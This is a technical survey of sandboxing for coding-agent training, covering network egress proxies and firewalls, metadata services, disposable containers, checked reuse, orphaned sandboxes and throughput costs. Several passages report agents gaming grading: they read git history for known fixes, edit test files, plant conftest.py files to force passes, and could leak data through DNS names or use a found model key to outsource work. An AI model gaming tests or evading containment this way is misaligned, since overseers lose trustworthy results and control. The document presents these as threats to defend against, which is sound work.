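A list of permitted destinations is hard to enforce because the kernel identifies them by address, not by website name. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for controlling coding agents, points out that a package installation and a data leak can look identical at this level, since each is a connection to some address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, notes that the addresses of outside services also change. On DeepSeek's platform, a task can request access to PyPI, the public Python package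 registry, but not to npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Huang and colleagues enforce this with eBPF programs that check only the address, port and protocol, so the platform has to translate each name into the right addresses.

A proxy can work with names because the program asks it for a site by name, and the proxy checks the list before making the connection itself. Operators usually set environment variables that tell programs to use the proxy, but an agent can delete them. As *Arctic-SWE* puts it, "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment." A firewall therefore has to block every other way out.

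*Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in restricted environments, combines a proxy with such a firewall. The firewall rule applies to the agent's user account, so it also covers any process the agent starts. The proxy permits 205 domains that developers commonly use, with no additions for particular tasks. If the set-up can't establish one of its restrictions, the run fails.

How the network blocks a request also affects the run. If a firewall silently drops packets, a program may wait a long time for an answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of another training system, describes a proxy that instead immediately returns an error with the reason. An agent can then see that the policy forbids the download and stop looking for a fault in its own code.

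The Avalon-M1 proxy also has an audit mode, which records what the policy would have refused but blocks nothing. An operator can use it to draw up the list of allowed sites by running known correct solutions and seeing which sites they contact, and then start enforcing the policy. Logging alone is weak permanent protection, since someone usually reads the log only after the damage is done.

### Name lookup, metadata services and incoming connections

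Before a program can connect to `pypi.org`, it has to look up the site's address on a name server. If the operator blocks all outgoing traffic, this lookup normally fails first, and the agent gets an unknown-host error.

Allowing name lookups lets a program send small amounts of data out of the sandbox. If it looked up `password123.example.com`, an ordinary name server would forward the full name, including the password, to the server responsible for `example.com`. A bug is unlikely to do this, but an agent that keeps trying other routes might. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows lookups only through the cluster's own name server. This limits which servers the sandbox contacts directly, but the name server may still forward the query outside the cluster. A proxy can prevent the leak by checking each name before looking it up, so the sandbox doesn't need a name server.

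The cloud metadata service, which supplies a machine's credentials, has an internal address, so a rule that blocks only internet traffic doesn't block access to it. AWS lets operators limit how many network hops the service's replies can travel, and a limit of one usually keeps them from reaching containers. Amazon's cluster has a limit of two, so sandboxes without rules on outgoing traffic could get access tokens for the service. Yan and colleagues deliberately didn't test whether those tokens would yield credentials. The hop limit is unchanged, so other containers without the rules are still exposed.

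The cluster's control server is another internal target. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives agents no route to it, and Sandman's sandboxes don't carry the token that Kubernetes containers often use to log in to it.

Incoming connections need rules too. A sandbox that receives commands over the network has to send back their output, so rules that block outgoing traffic normally make an exception for replies. Anyone who can connect may therefore be able to both send commands and take data out. That is how Amazon's unauthenticated helper program undermined sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. The setup in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* denies traffic in both directions by default.

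### Rules inside the sandbox: Sandman

Sandman installs its network rules inside each sandbox because its account on the cluster doesn't have permission to create Kubernetes network policies.

Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods, and the containers in a pod share one network namespace. The rules that Sandman's set-up containers write in that namespace therefore also apply to the container for the generated code. The outbound rules block everything except loopback traffic and replies. The inbound rules let only the trainer's containers and the host machine reach the helper's port.

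Together, the two guards raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds when one client created sandboxes one at a time. The extra 1.5 seconds would be less than 0.2% of an average LEGO-RL trial, which lasts about 15 minutes, but a larger share of a short grading run.

Yan and colleagues also requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, using 16 client processes with the same pacing in each case:

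| Configuration | Half the sandboxes usable | All usable |
|---|---|---|
| No guards, three runs | 100–104 s | 237–282 s |
| Both guards, one run | 154 s | 315 s |

The guarded configuration ran only once on a shared cluster, so the exact difference is uncertain. All 10,000 sandboxes became usable in every run.

Putting the rules inside the sandbox makes them depend on the runtime. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that the outbound guard uses, so Amazon might have to rebuild the guard if it moved Sandman from runc to gVisor. Sandman now labels a sandbox as blocked only if it installs the rules, because sandboxes with that label had reached the internet in a live check.

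### A separate network component: Beam

Reflection AI avoids this dependence on the runtime by giving each sandbox a separate network component. The component uses gVisor's network stack as a library, even when the sandbox is a microVM. It receives the sandbox's packets, matches them to connections, and opens a new connection for permitted traffic. For other traffic, it can drop the packets or refuse the connection.

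Permitted connections then go through a tunnel to an egress service that all the sandboxes in a cluster share. The tunnel carries the sandbox's identity and policy, so the service can log each request under the right sandbox. The service can also send package requests to an internal mirror or a fixed registry snapshot, and cache files that many sandboxes download, but some requests still go to outside servers.

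When a web connection is encrypted, a proxy can usually see which site a program is contacting, but not which page or file it requests. To see that, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic by impersonating the site. For example, it presents its own certificate for `pypi.org`, signed by a certificate authority that the operator runs, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site.

The program accepts that certificate only if it trusts the operator's authority. Reflection AI added the authority to the trusted lists of the operating system and several language runtimes, and configured common package managers to use it. Programs that keep their own list need additional work. Programs with strict certificate pinning accept only a particular certificate or key, so they can't work with interception. A correct solution could therefore fail because of the network policy even though the policy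 allows its destination.

### Rules that change during the run: LEGO-RL

LEGO-RL controls the network from a sidecar, a helper container that runs alongside the agent's container for the whole attempt. The sidecar has the privileges to change the firewall and the agent doesn't, so the agent can't switch off the rules even if it controls everything in its own container.

LEGO-RL's firewall needs different rules for each phase of the attempt because the agent and the final tests run in the same sandbox. Setting up the project may require downloads that would give the agent access to the answer if they were still allowed when it started work. Sandman grades in a separate sandbox, so it can set the rules for each job when it creates that job's sandbox.

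If the rules change during a run, the agent might start while the set-up rules still apply and briefly be able to download anything. In *Avalon-M1*, the call that changes the rules returns only once the new rules are in force, and the system makes this change before the agent's first command.

The firewall can't remove answers that are already in the sandbox, such as those in the project's version history. LEGO-RL's agents read that history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases before the developers hid it. The system now reduces the history to a single entry while the agent works and restores the original for grading.

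### Installing one package under three policies

Suppose a project's tests need `freezegun`, a Python library for simulating dates, and the task image doesn't include it. The agent runs `pip install freezegun`. Normally, pip, Python's package installer, gets the list of versions from `pypi.org`, then downloads the files from a second site, `files.pythonhosted.org`. It also installs `python-dateutil`, which freezegun needs.

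Without a network, pip can't find the address of `pypi.org`, so it retries a few times and reports an error. The agent might write a simple replacement for the library, or waste the rest of its time looking for another copy. If the tests can't run without freezegun, every attempt gets zero, and the score reflects the missing package instead of the model's ability. The operator can fix this by adding the missing libraries to the image, but only if someone notices the problem.

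With an internal mirror, pip gets both libraries from a server the operator controls. If the mirror serves a fixed snapshot, all eight attempts in a GRPO group get the same versions. The installation fails if the snapshot lacks either library. Some other packages would fail even if the mirror had them, because their installers download extra files, such as a browser for automated testing, from other servers.

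If the operator permits only listed destinations, the list has to include both `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` for pip to install packages from PyPI. With only `pypi.org`, pip finds the right version and then fails to download it. Even when both are listed, pip normally installs the newest compatible release, so two attempts made a month apart might use different code.

### A permitted service brings its own reach

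Now suppose the task is to fix a bug in freezegun itself. An agent with access to PyPI can download a later release in which the maintainers have already fixed the bug. The proxy allows this as an ordinary package download from a permitted site. Blocking the website where the project keeps its code doesn't help, because the agent can get the same fix from PyPI.

*Avalon-M1* describes this problem in training tasks written in Go. Go's public module proxy lets programs download packages, but it also serves any later commit (a saved version of the code) from the task's own project. An operator could block requests for that project, because the Avalon-M1 proxy can check the path of a request as well as the site name. But the operator would also have to find and block copies of the project under other owners' names, which carry the same version tags.

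More detailed rules can still limit what a program can do on a service. Avalon-M1's machine-learning tasks may download models but not datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts both. The proxy can also distinguish reading from uploading by the type of web request. Blocking uploads makes leaks harder but doesn't rule them out, because a program can put a password in the address of a page it requests.

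The 205 permitted domains in *Permission Denied* include OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The agent software needs a connection to its model, but an agent that found the access key could in principle send the whole task to a different model and submit the answer as its own.

For package registries, using a snapshot from before the fix is more thorough than blocking individual projects, because the snapshot excludes all later releases, whatever their package name. The operator has to match the snapshot to each task's date, and a task that needs a newer package will fail.

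## What does throwing the environment away after each run prevent?

Even behind a strict firewall, a program can damage its own sandbox by deleting the tests, upgrading the wrong library or leaving a server running. Operators can keep this damage from affecting the next run by deleting the sandbox and starting a new one from the original task image. A sandbox that lasts for only one run is called an ephemeral environment.

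### A read-only image and a disposable layer

A container's file system is usually an overlay, a set of layers that Linux presents as one file system. The read-only task image is at the bottom, and each container gets an empty writable layer on top. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks in the top layer first and then works downwards. When the program changes a file from the image, the kernel first copies the file into the writable layer, and the program changes the copy.

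The runtime discards the environment by killing the container's processes and deleting its writable layer. None of the program's changes reached the image, so this removes them all, including damage that nobody thought to look for, and the runtime doesn't need a record of what the program did.

An agent might upgrade a library, start a database in the background and log in to a package registry, whose client saves an access token in the home directory. If the next attempt used the same sandbox, the upgraded library might change its test results, the old database might still occupy the port its own database needs, and its agent could read the token. Deleting the sandbox removes all three. With a microVM, the operator gets the same result by deleting its writable disk and memory.

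A new sandbox matches the last one only if both start from the same image. Operators often refer to an image by a tag, a label that someone can later move to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same files. Yan and colleagues used digests in all their training runs and experiments so that rollouts and grading started from identical images.

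### Effects outside the sandbox

Deleting the sandbox doesn't restore a file that the program changed in a writable host folder, or recall data that it sent over the network. It also doesn't cancel a stolen access token, which anyone who has received a copy can use until the operator revokes it.

The agent in the previous section that reset a live database would have done permanent damage even if its sandbox had existed for only a minute. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limit for its own system, which returns a running sandbox to an earlier state. After such a return, a program can safely repeat a package download, but undoing a database write requires help from outside the sandbox. The database could hold the changes in a transaction until the run ends, or the operator could delay outgoing messages. The operator could also run a compensating action, such as deleting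 a record that the agent created, but this doesn't work for an email that someone has already read.

### Why resetting the repository isn't enough

Creating a sandbox takes time, so an operator might prefer to clean and reuse the old one. Git, the version-control system that most of these projects use, seems to make this easy. `git reset --hard` restores tracked files, and `git clean` deletes untracked ones.

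Both commands work only on the project's directory. They don't remove libraries that the last run installed elsewhere, or stop processes that it left running in the background. Even inside the project, they leave git's settings and hooks in place. Hooks are scripts that git runs at events such as a commit. Python also reads small path files in its package directory when it starts, and these can contain code. If one run leaves a faulty path file there, every later Python process in the sandbox may run that code, even if the repository looks clean.

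Yan and colleagues tested how much this affects grading by combining real patches with planted debris. They ran 787 gradings across 86 tasks under each clean-up method. With a plain reset, 64 gradings had the wrong outcome, including all 60 that followed planted debris. Their own method, checked reuse, produced no wrong outcomes, though the true share of affected tasks could still be as high as 3.4%. Because they planted the debris, the 64 errors don't show how often a plain reset would fail in ordinary training.

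### Checked reuse

Sandman can reuse a grading sandbox if it first verifies that the sandbox is back in its original condition. When Sandman creates a sandbox, a helper program records a baseline of the repository, installed packages, parts of the system and home directories, environment variables, the time zone and running processes. This takes 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. After each grading, the helper compares the sandbox with the baseline and repairs any differences it can. If the repair fails, Sandman deletes the sandbox. It reuses each sandbox at most eight times.

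The baseline has to record file contents. Some task images contain project files that someone edited after the last commit, so git lists those files as modified from the start. An earlier version of the check looked only at git's list and missed further edits to them, because the list didn't change. The current version stores fingerprints of the files and can restore their exact bytes.

The check still covers only what the baseline includes. By default, it leaves out shared memory and installed files more than two directory levels down, and it doesn't check directory permissions. Deleting the sandbox would remove changes to any of these.

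How often a sandbox can be reused depends heavily on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, 8 of 64,199 checks required a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, a collection of Python tasks for training coding agents, 593 of 2,505 did (23.7%). Running SWE-Gym's tests often rebuilt compiled files or changed package records, so the sandbox no longer matched its baseline.

Reusing sandboxes also saves less than one might expect, because a reused sandbox keeps its processors and memory reserved while it waits for its next job. In three pairs of training runs, Yan and colleagues compared reuse with a warm pool, a stock of sandboxes started in advance and each used for only one grading. Reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29%. But in simulations based on eight recorded workloads, it increased the total hours that sandboxes existed by 2 to 60% compared with the single-use pool. Creating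 each sandbox on demand took the fewest hours in all eight. Reuse is therefore most useful when the cluster has difficulty creating sandboxes fast enough, and Sandman leaves it off by default.

The training comparison also showed that checking a sandbox against its baseline cannot catch a fault already present when the baseline was taken. Yan and colleagues repeated each grading from a reused sandbox in a fresh one, and the two verdicts agreed in 3,642 of 3,646 cases. Three of the four disagreements came from one sandbox whose test software was faulty before the first grading. Because the sandbox matched its baseline, Sandman kept using it.

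Sandman now also retires a sandbox if its result differs from an earlier one for the same patch and tests. When Yan and colleagues replayed 69,812 gradings with this rule, it caught two of three faulty sandboxes early, but also retired three healthy ones because of unreliable tests. They never found the cause of the original fault, because they had deleted the sandbox before anyone inspected it. Operators who want to investigate strange results therefore have to copy out the logs and files before deleting a sandbox.

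### Why grading needs a clean sandbox

By the time an agent finishes, it has changed even a fresh sandbox, so Sandman moves only the patch to a clean one for grading. But the patch can also include files that affect the grading. Pytest, the test program that many Python projects use, automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` in the directories it tests. Such a file can legitimately prepare test data, but it can also skip tests or change their reported results. An agent could make a failing test pass by adding one to the project, and an ordinary patch would carry the file into the clean sandbox.

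Sandman now leaves test-configuration files out of patches, but it didn't during the October training runs. Yan and colleagues later confirmed that a planted test-configuration file could make a patch pass without fixing the bug. They searched 72,496 different patches from 56 of the 122 runs and found ten successful attempts whose patches contained such files. None of those files had changed a verdict. Nobody has searched the other 66 runs, so planted files may have changed verdicts there.

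If the task image already contains edits to the project, the extracted patch may include them along with the agent's. It then fails to apply in the grading sandbox, where the image's edits are already present, and a correct solution could get zero. When this happens, Sandman removes the image's edits and tries again. In a short validation run, it had to do this in 165 of 640 gradings, all from six of the 23 tasks.

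*LEGO-RL* describes a system that grades an agent's work in the same sandbox the agent used, so its developers have to protect the tests separately. Before they added this protection, agents edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4% of cases. Some of these edits may have been innocent, since programmers often update tests when they change code. The system now keeps the official tests out of the sandbox until grading and reverts any edits the agent made to test files.

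### Answers inside the image

Throwing the sandbox away after each run doesn't remove an answer stored in the image, because the next run starts from the same image. Suppose an agent's task is to fix a bug in a project. If the image's creator copied the project's git repository after the maintainers had fixed the bug, the fix may still be in the history even though the visible files are from before it. The agent can then find the fix with ordinary git commands, without a network connection.

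This is why the system in *LEGO-RL* hides the git history until the agent has stopped. It can't delete the history because verification sometimes depends on it. For example, some projects calculate their version number from git tags, and a test that checks the version could fail without them.

Sandman's second sandbox would not solve this problem on its own. If the agent has copied the historical fix into its patch, the patch will pass the tests in any clean environment because the fix is correct. The operator has to remove the fix before the agent starts.

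### Sandboxes that nobody deletes

An operator who relies on disposal also has to make sure it happens. A sandbox that is not deleted after its run keeps processor time and memory reserved, and any program inside it may keep running. At Amazon, one cause of these orphaned sandboxes was a request that the training software had abandoned.

In an early version of Sandman, a worker could reach its time limit and cancel its sandbox request after Kubernetes had accepted it. Cancelling also stopped the cleanup code, so the sandbox became ready with no worker waiting for it, while the original worker tried again and created another.

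During one stress test, Yan and colleagues recorded 13,516 rollout sandboxes. Sandman deleted 7,612 of them, and the other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them at the end of the job. Up to 1,723 of those may have been in proper use near the end, so at least 4,181 were kept for no purpose. At Sandman's usual size of 8 GiB, these would reserve about 33,000 GiB of memory. Yan and colleagues' upper estimates of the GPU time the training job lost range from 974 to 1,347 hours.

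A sandbox can also outlive its run even when nobody cancels the run. Kubernetes may create the sandbox but return an error, so the worker proceeds as if it doesn't exist. A request to delete the sandbox may also fail, or the confirmation of the deletion may get lost.

Sandman now manages every sandbox request that Kubernetes has accepted, whatever the worker does. If the worker cancels, Sandman waits for the sandbox to start, then deletes it or keeps it for another job. It retries failed deletions until Kubernetes confirms them. Kubernetes also records which training job owns each sandbox and removes any that remain when it deletes the trainer's own container.

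After an unclear error, Sandman looks up the sandbox by name and deletes it only if it carries the original request's unique identifier, because another job may already be using that name. Yan and colleagues also tried simpler clean-up code that deleted the named sandbox after any error. When they set up a name conflict, this code deleted the other job's sandbox in all 40 trials.

They tested the final version in 1,000 simulated trials, covering 25 possible points of failure, and in 25 trials on a real cluster. None of the trials left a sandbox without an owner. The simulation used a stand-in for Kubernetes, so it doesn't show how the code behaves on an overloaded cluster. Sandman also loses its list of pending deletions if the process managing them stops, and it doesn't regularly search for sandboxes without an owner.

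Yan and colleagues started 300 sandboxes in each of several systems and cancelled requests at random moments in the first ten seconds. Sandman and agent-sandbox left no sandboxes running, but OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left 191 running after 215 cancellations. The researchers had set OpenSandbox's sandboxes to expire after four hours instead of the default ten minutes. A maximum lifetime eventually removes forgotten sandboxes even if all other clean-up fails, but the operator has to set it longer than the longest legitimate run.

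Processes can also be orphaned inside a sandbox in much the same way. If a command exceeds its time limit and the helper program kills only that command, any processes it started may keep running. Sandman's helper now kills the whole process group. This worked fully in seven of eight test scenarios, but a process that had started its own session survived. The surviving process doesn't matter if Sandman is about to delete the sandbox.

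### Going back one step with DeltaBox

Deleting the whole sandbox is wasteful if only the latest step went wrong. Some agents use tree search, in which they try several next steps from the same point and return to the most promising one. To do this reliably, the system has to restore both the files and the running programs. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the agent's chat history misses what its commands did to the operating system, while saving everything after every turn adds too much overhead.

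Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox reduces that overhead by saving only what has changed. It saves the files by freezing the current writable layer and putting a new, empty one on top. It restores them by dropping the layers added since the save and starting another writable layer. Linux's standard overlay filesystem fixes its layers when the runtime mounts it, so changing them normally requires restarting the agent's process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds in the tests. Dong and colleagues modified the overlay so the process can keep running during the switch.

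DeltaBox saves the process by forking it. The kernel makes a copy that shares the original's memory until one of them changes something, and DeltaBox keeps this copy frozen. To return to the saved state, it kills the current process and forks the frozen copy. In the background, it also saves the process to disk with CRIU, a Linux tool. It restores from disk if it has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, or if the agent had other threads or child processes running, because forking doesn't copy them.

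The tests replayed recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with an average of 26 saves and 28 returns per search. E2B and CubeSandbox, two other sandbox systems in the comparison, save and restore whole microVMs.

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to go back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
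| Firecracker snapshots with saved disk changes | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating all commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox took 9.3 ms to roll back using the version on disk. Saving didn't delay the agent, because DeltaBox did it while the agent was waiting for the model. In a replay of 12 complete searches, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time the model and its commands took, while E2B added 64 to 86% and CubeSandbox added 74 to 104%.

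These speeds also make it practical to undo the side effects of testing. DeltaBox can save the state, run the tests, record the result and restore the saved state, so caches and temporary files from the tests don't affect the agent's next step. The same mechanism can start several attempts from one prepared process, at 0.6 to 5.1 ms each for groups of up to 64.

Frozen copies take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original size within 28 saves. DeltaBox can delete copies that the search can no longer reach. It can also skip saving after commands that only read files, and rerun those commands if it has to go back. Such commands accounted for 77% of the saves in one test.

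Dong and colleagues ran 61 correctness checks on the modified file system, and all passed. The checks covered cases such as files that a program still had open during a switch, but they did not cover the half of the system that handles processes.

DeltaBox gains some of its speed by separating attempts less strictly than E2B and CubeSandbox do. All branches of a search run in one microVM and share its kernel, so a kernel crash would end all of them. When DeltaBox rolls back to an earlier state, it restores only the files in the project directory it manages. If an agent saves an access token in its home directory, rolling back leaves the token there, and the other branches may be able to read it. An operator would still need to delete the whole microVM before giving the machine's resources to another task.

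## How much throughput does isolation cost?

Every layer described so far takes time, memory or both. Operators of training systems mainly care about throughput, the number of rollouts the system completes per hour. A slow sandbox doesn't always reduce throughput, because thousands of others run at the same time and the model may be slower than any of them.

### From seconds to worker-hours

Graviet and colleagues call the time that sandbox systems add to training the "rollout infrastructure tax" and divide it into four parts. Creation is the time taken to provide a new environment, and readiness is the wait from then until the first command can run. Per-action overhead is the time added to each command, including the time to return its output. Orchestration is the time taken by schedulers and other control software. The tax excludes the time spent generating commands with the model and computing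 rewards.

Delay per rollout = creation + readiness + (number of actions × average cost per action) + orchestration

The sandbox is created and made ready only once per rollout, so start-up slows short rollouts proportionally more. One second of start-up is equivalent to adding 100 milliseconds to each action in a 10-action rollout, but only about 7 milliseconds to each action in a 150-action rollout.

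To estimate the cost of a whole training run, Graviet and colleagues multiply the number of rollouts by the delay in seconds and divide by 3,600:

Worker-hours = number of rollouts × delay per rollout / 3,600

One worker-hour means that one worker program was busy with a rollout for an hour. For one million rollouts of 150 actions each, small delays add up as follows:

| Extra delay | Extra seconds per rollout | Worker-hours |
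|---|---|---|
| 1 second per rollout | 1 | 278 |
| 10 milliseconds per action | 1.5 | 417 |
| 100 milliseconds per action | 15 | 4,167 |

Running more rollouts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total worker-hours. With 1,000 workers, the 4,167 worker-hours in the last row would take a little over four hours, and the operator would have to pay for all 1,000 workers throughout.

### Four ways to run the same commands

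Graviet and colleagues used this method to compare a single container, a hosted sandbox, a container managed by Kubernetes, and a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. They ran three workloads 100 times each on every service. The lightest was a minimal command. The second inspected code in a small Python project that was already loaded. The heaviest downloaded the project, inspected the code, applied a patch and ran tests.

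Cold-start times differed by a factor of up to 110. The hosted sandbox was fastest, followed by the single container, the Kubernetes container and the cloud virtual machine. On the heaviest workload, the gap between fastest and slowest shrank to a factor of about 1.9, because the work took up a much larger share of the total time.

Graviet and colleagues also timed longer sequences of commands. The fastest service took 23.4 seconds to run 150 actions, and the slowest took 42.5 seconds, 1.8 times as long. They calculate that one million such rollouts would take 6,495 worker-hours on the fastest service and 11,811 on the slowest, a difference of 5,316.

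The 19-second difference is smaller relative to a complete rollout, which includes the model's own time. Huang and colleagues found that half the containers in a sample from DeepSeek's platform lasted at least 17.4 minutes, and 19 seconds would be less than 2% of that.

Graviet and colleagues work for a sandbox vendor, so they have a commercial interest in the finding that the choice of service matters. Their study also can't show how much time the isolation boundary takes. A cloud virtual machine is slow to start partly because the provider has to find a machine and boot a full operating system on it. Firecracker, which uses the same kind of boundary, can boot a small guest in about 125 milliseconds. The hosted sandbox started faster than the single container, which also suggests that the boundary alone doesn't determine startup time, though Graviet and colleagues don't say how the hosted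 sandbox isolates its programs.

The comparison also left out provider-specific optimizations, such as loading images in advance, that a large training system would normally use. Every run used the same commands, which makes the comparison fair but less like a real agent's work.

### Ten thousand requests at once

Training systems rarely create sandboxes at a steady rate. One of Amazon's October campaigns averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Yan and colleagues therefore compared Sandman with three open-source systems by sending each 10,000 requests at once from 16 client processes. They counted a sandbox as usable when its first command succeeded.

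Sandman, agent-sandbox and OpenSandbox, which create containers through Kubernetes, ran one at a time on the same 40 machines. CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from snapshots, ran on 42 other machines of the same type, with nested virtualization.

| System and settings | Usable sandboxes | Half usable after | All usable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman, default | 10,000 | 116 s | 308 s |
| agent-sandbox, default | 1,124 | – | – |
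| agent-sandbox, with retries | 6,459 | – | – |
| agent-sandbox, with retries, pacing and spreading | 10,000 | 198 s | 547 s |
| OpenSandbox, with pacing | 5,552 | – | – |
| CubeSandbox, with the first command retried | 8,860 | – | – |

Agent-sandbox delivered far more sandboxes once Yan and colleagues slowed the rate of client requests. The machines had room for all 10,000 sandboxes, but every new container also relies on shared Kubernetes services to check the request, choose a machine and assign a network address. Too many requests at once can overwhelm these services. Earlier versions of Sandman failed in the same way when trying to create 100 to 200 sandboxes per second.

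Where sandboxes are placed also affects how quickly they start. In another test, Yan and colleagues created two batches of 1,000 sandboxes, at ten per second. Kubernetes' default scheduling put up to 65 on one machine, and 254 failed to get a network address at the first attempt. When Sandman requested that they be spread out, no machine received more than three and none failed. The slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds to become ready with default scheduling and at least 8 seconds when spread out. The test compared a single pair of batches on a shared cluster, so conditions may have changed between the two.

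The burst results need some caution because Yan and colleagues were testing their own system. They say they spent more effort tuning Sandman and that their OpenSandbox and CubeSandbox set-ups may not have been optimal. They ran most configurations only once. In the tuned comparison, agent-sandbox could create at most 53 sandboxes per second, while Sandman's 16 clients together could request up to 320. With a single client process instead, agent-sandbox delivered all 10,000 sandboxes in 259 to 301 seconds over four runs. Sandman's runs without network rules took a similar 237 to 282 seconds.

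### Creation and commands without a crowd

Yan and colleagues also had one client create sandboxes one at a time, which removes the effect of simultaneous requests. In a separate test with SWE-bench task images, they measured how long the three Kubernetes systems took to run a command that does nothing.

| System | Creation | First command | Later commands, SWE-bench images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandman | 2.18 s | 2.8 ms | 2.0 ms |
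| agent-sandbox | 1.45 s | 16 ms | 14.3 ms |
| OpenSandbox | 2.46 s | 206 ms | 203.5 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 0.08 s | 151 ms | – |

CubeSandbox had the strongest boundary of the four and by far the shortest creation time, though its microVMs had only a quarter of a processor and 1 GiB of memory, compared with one processor and 2 GiB for the containers. About a fifth of the microVMs weren't ready for their first command and needed a retry, but all worked within 0.33 seconds of creation. A microVM restored from a snapshot can therefore start faster than an ordinary container started through Kubernetes.

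Some of the containers' start-up time has little to do with isolation. Sandman first checks whether a container is ready one second after it starts, then every two seconds, so a container that becomes ready between checks waits for the next one. An earlier version also gave each sandbox a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name that forwards traffic to it. Even when the sandbox was already running, the first successful command took 2.3 seconds through a Service, compared with 0.05 seconds when the worker used the sandbox's address directly.

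The time per command varies even more between systems. It is 2.0 milliseconds in Sandman, 14.3 in agent-sandbox and 203.5 in OpenSandbox. For a rollout of 150 commands, that adds up to 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds respectively. Over a million such rollouts, it is about 83, 596 and 8,479 worker-hours. All three systems run the commands in containers, so nearly all of the difference must come from how they deliver a command and return its output. Agent-sandbox applied the default seccomp filter, which Sandman lacks, but a filter typically adds only a fraction of a microsecond to each system call.

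### Image delivery

Before a machine can start a container from a new task image, it normally has to pull (download and unpack) the image. Yan and colleagues looked at 652 recorded sandbox creations for SWE-Gym tasks, whose compressed images were 1.3 to 8.4 GB in size. Creation took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to pull the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had the image.

The images weren't assigned to machines at random, but the difference persisted when Yan and colleagues compared sandboxes created from the same image, either on the same machine or within the same half-hour. The true delay is probably larger, because the comparison left out another 359 sandboxes that had longer image pulls but lacked the necessary records.

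This gap of 13 seconds is much longer than the delay most isolation boundaries add. In tests by Young and colleagues, gVisor took only about 0.1 seconds longer than runc to create and remove a container. Sandman's network rules add 1.5 seconds. Slow starts may therefore have a cause other than isolation.

SWE-MiniSandbox takes less time to set up than Docker. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the steps of starting a container, such as creating namespaces and control groups and starting the runtime. But SWE-MiniSandbox also does without task images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from its weaker isolation.

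A machine can avoid repeated pulls by keeping images on its local disk. This works well for Amazon, because each training run used only 24 to 88 images, and in one campaign about 80% of repeat requests for an image came within ten seconds of the previous request. DeepSeek's tasks are far more varied. In one week, its platform used more than 130 TB of images and other environment files, and half of the container images served no more than three sandboxes within a job.

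Most of that data is never read. Huang and colleagues sampled container images for five programming languages and recorded how much of the file data the sandboxes accessed:

| Language | Image size | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 4.9 GB | 8.7% |
| Go | 4.1 GB | 13.3% |
| Java | 12.1 GB | 9.2% |
| JavaScript | 9.6 GB | 4.2% |
| Python | 6.0 GB | 6.0% |

A full pull of the Python image would transfer 6 GB, of which programs would read about 360 MB. DeepSeek instead uses lazy loading, which fetches data only when a program needs it. Each machine keeps a local copy of the image's metadata, such as file names and directories, so it can look up a path without using the network. When a program opens a file, the kernel fetches the blocks that contain it from a shared storage system. New and changed files go to the machine's own disk.

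To test this, Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers on ten machines with a real evaluation workload. All tasks finished in about 35 minutes with lazy loading, the same as when every image was already on the local disks, compared with over 60 minutes with full pulls. Lazy loading also cut the data written to each machine's disk from over 1,600 GB to about 700 GB, which leaves more disk capacity for sandboxes that are already running.

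Lazy loading also works with stronger boundaries. DeepSeek loads microVM disks on demand in 256 KiB pieces, and *Beam Model Technical Report* describes lazy loading for a platform that runs both gVisor and microVMs. But programs may have to wait for the network the first time they read a file, and every running sandbox depends on the shared storage. Amazon decided against lazy loading because it would have required another component on every machine.

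How the files are packaged also affects throughput. At DeepSeek, a set of tasks took 79 minutes when each new sandbox unpacked a compressed archive of the project and its tools, but 45 minutes when the sandboxes mounted the same files as a shared read-only layer.

### What the boundary costs while programs run

Docker's seccomp filter added around 5% to the running time of ordinary applications in tests by Skarlatos and colleagues, and gVisor can slow file access much more. The effect on a rollout depends on how long its commands take to run compared with how long the model takes to generate its output.

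*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM-in-Sandbox, a system that gives a model a Docker container for general problems. On tasks involving mathematics, the sciences, long documents and instruction following, running commands in the sandbox took between 1.9 and 3.5% of the total time across four models. If stronger isolation had doubled the running time of every command, the total would have grown by at most 3.5%.

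These measurements come from models answering questions, without any training, and coding tasks often run longer commands. Amazon's coding sandboxes were idle 74 to 91% of the time while the model ran, so isolation that doubled the running time of commands could matter more for coding tasks, especially in projects that take minutes to compile or test.

*Caging the Agents (2026)*, which describes agents in a healthcare company, compares gVisor's delays with the model's response time, using approximate figures. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while a reply from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40% slower, but those agents rarely had to wait for files. A coding agent running a large test suite does have to wait for them, so the slower file reads would matter more in training.

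Memory can limit throughput even when programs run at full speed, because it limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a container used about 50 MB while idle and 200 MB at its peak. At that peak, 512 containers needed about 100 GB, or 5% of a 2 TB machine's memory.

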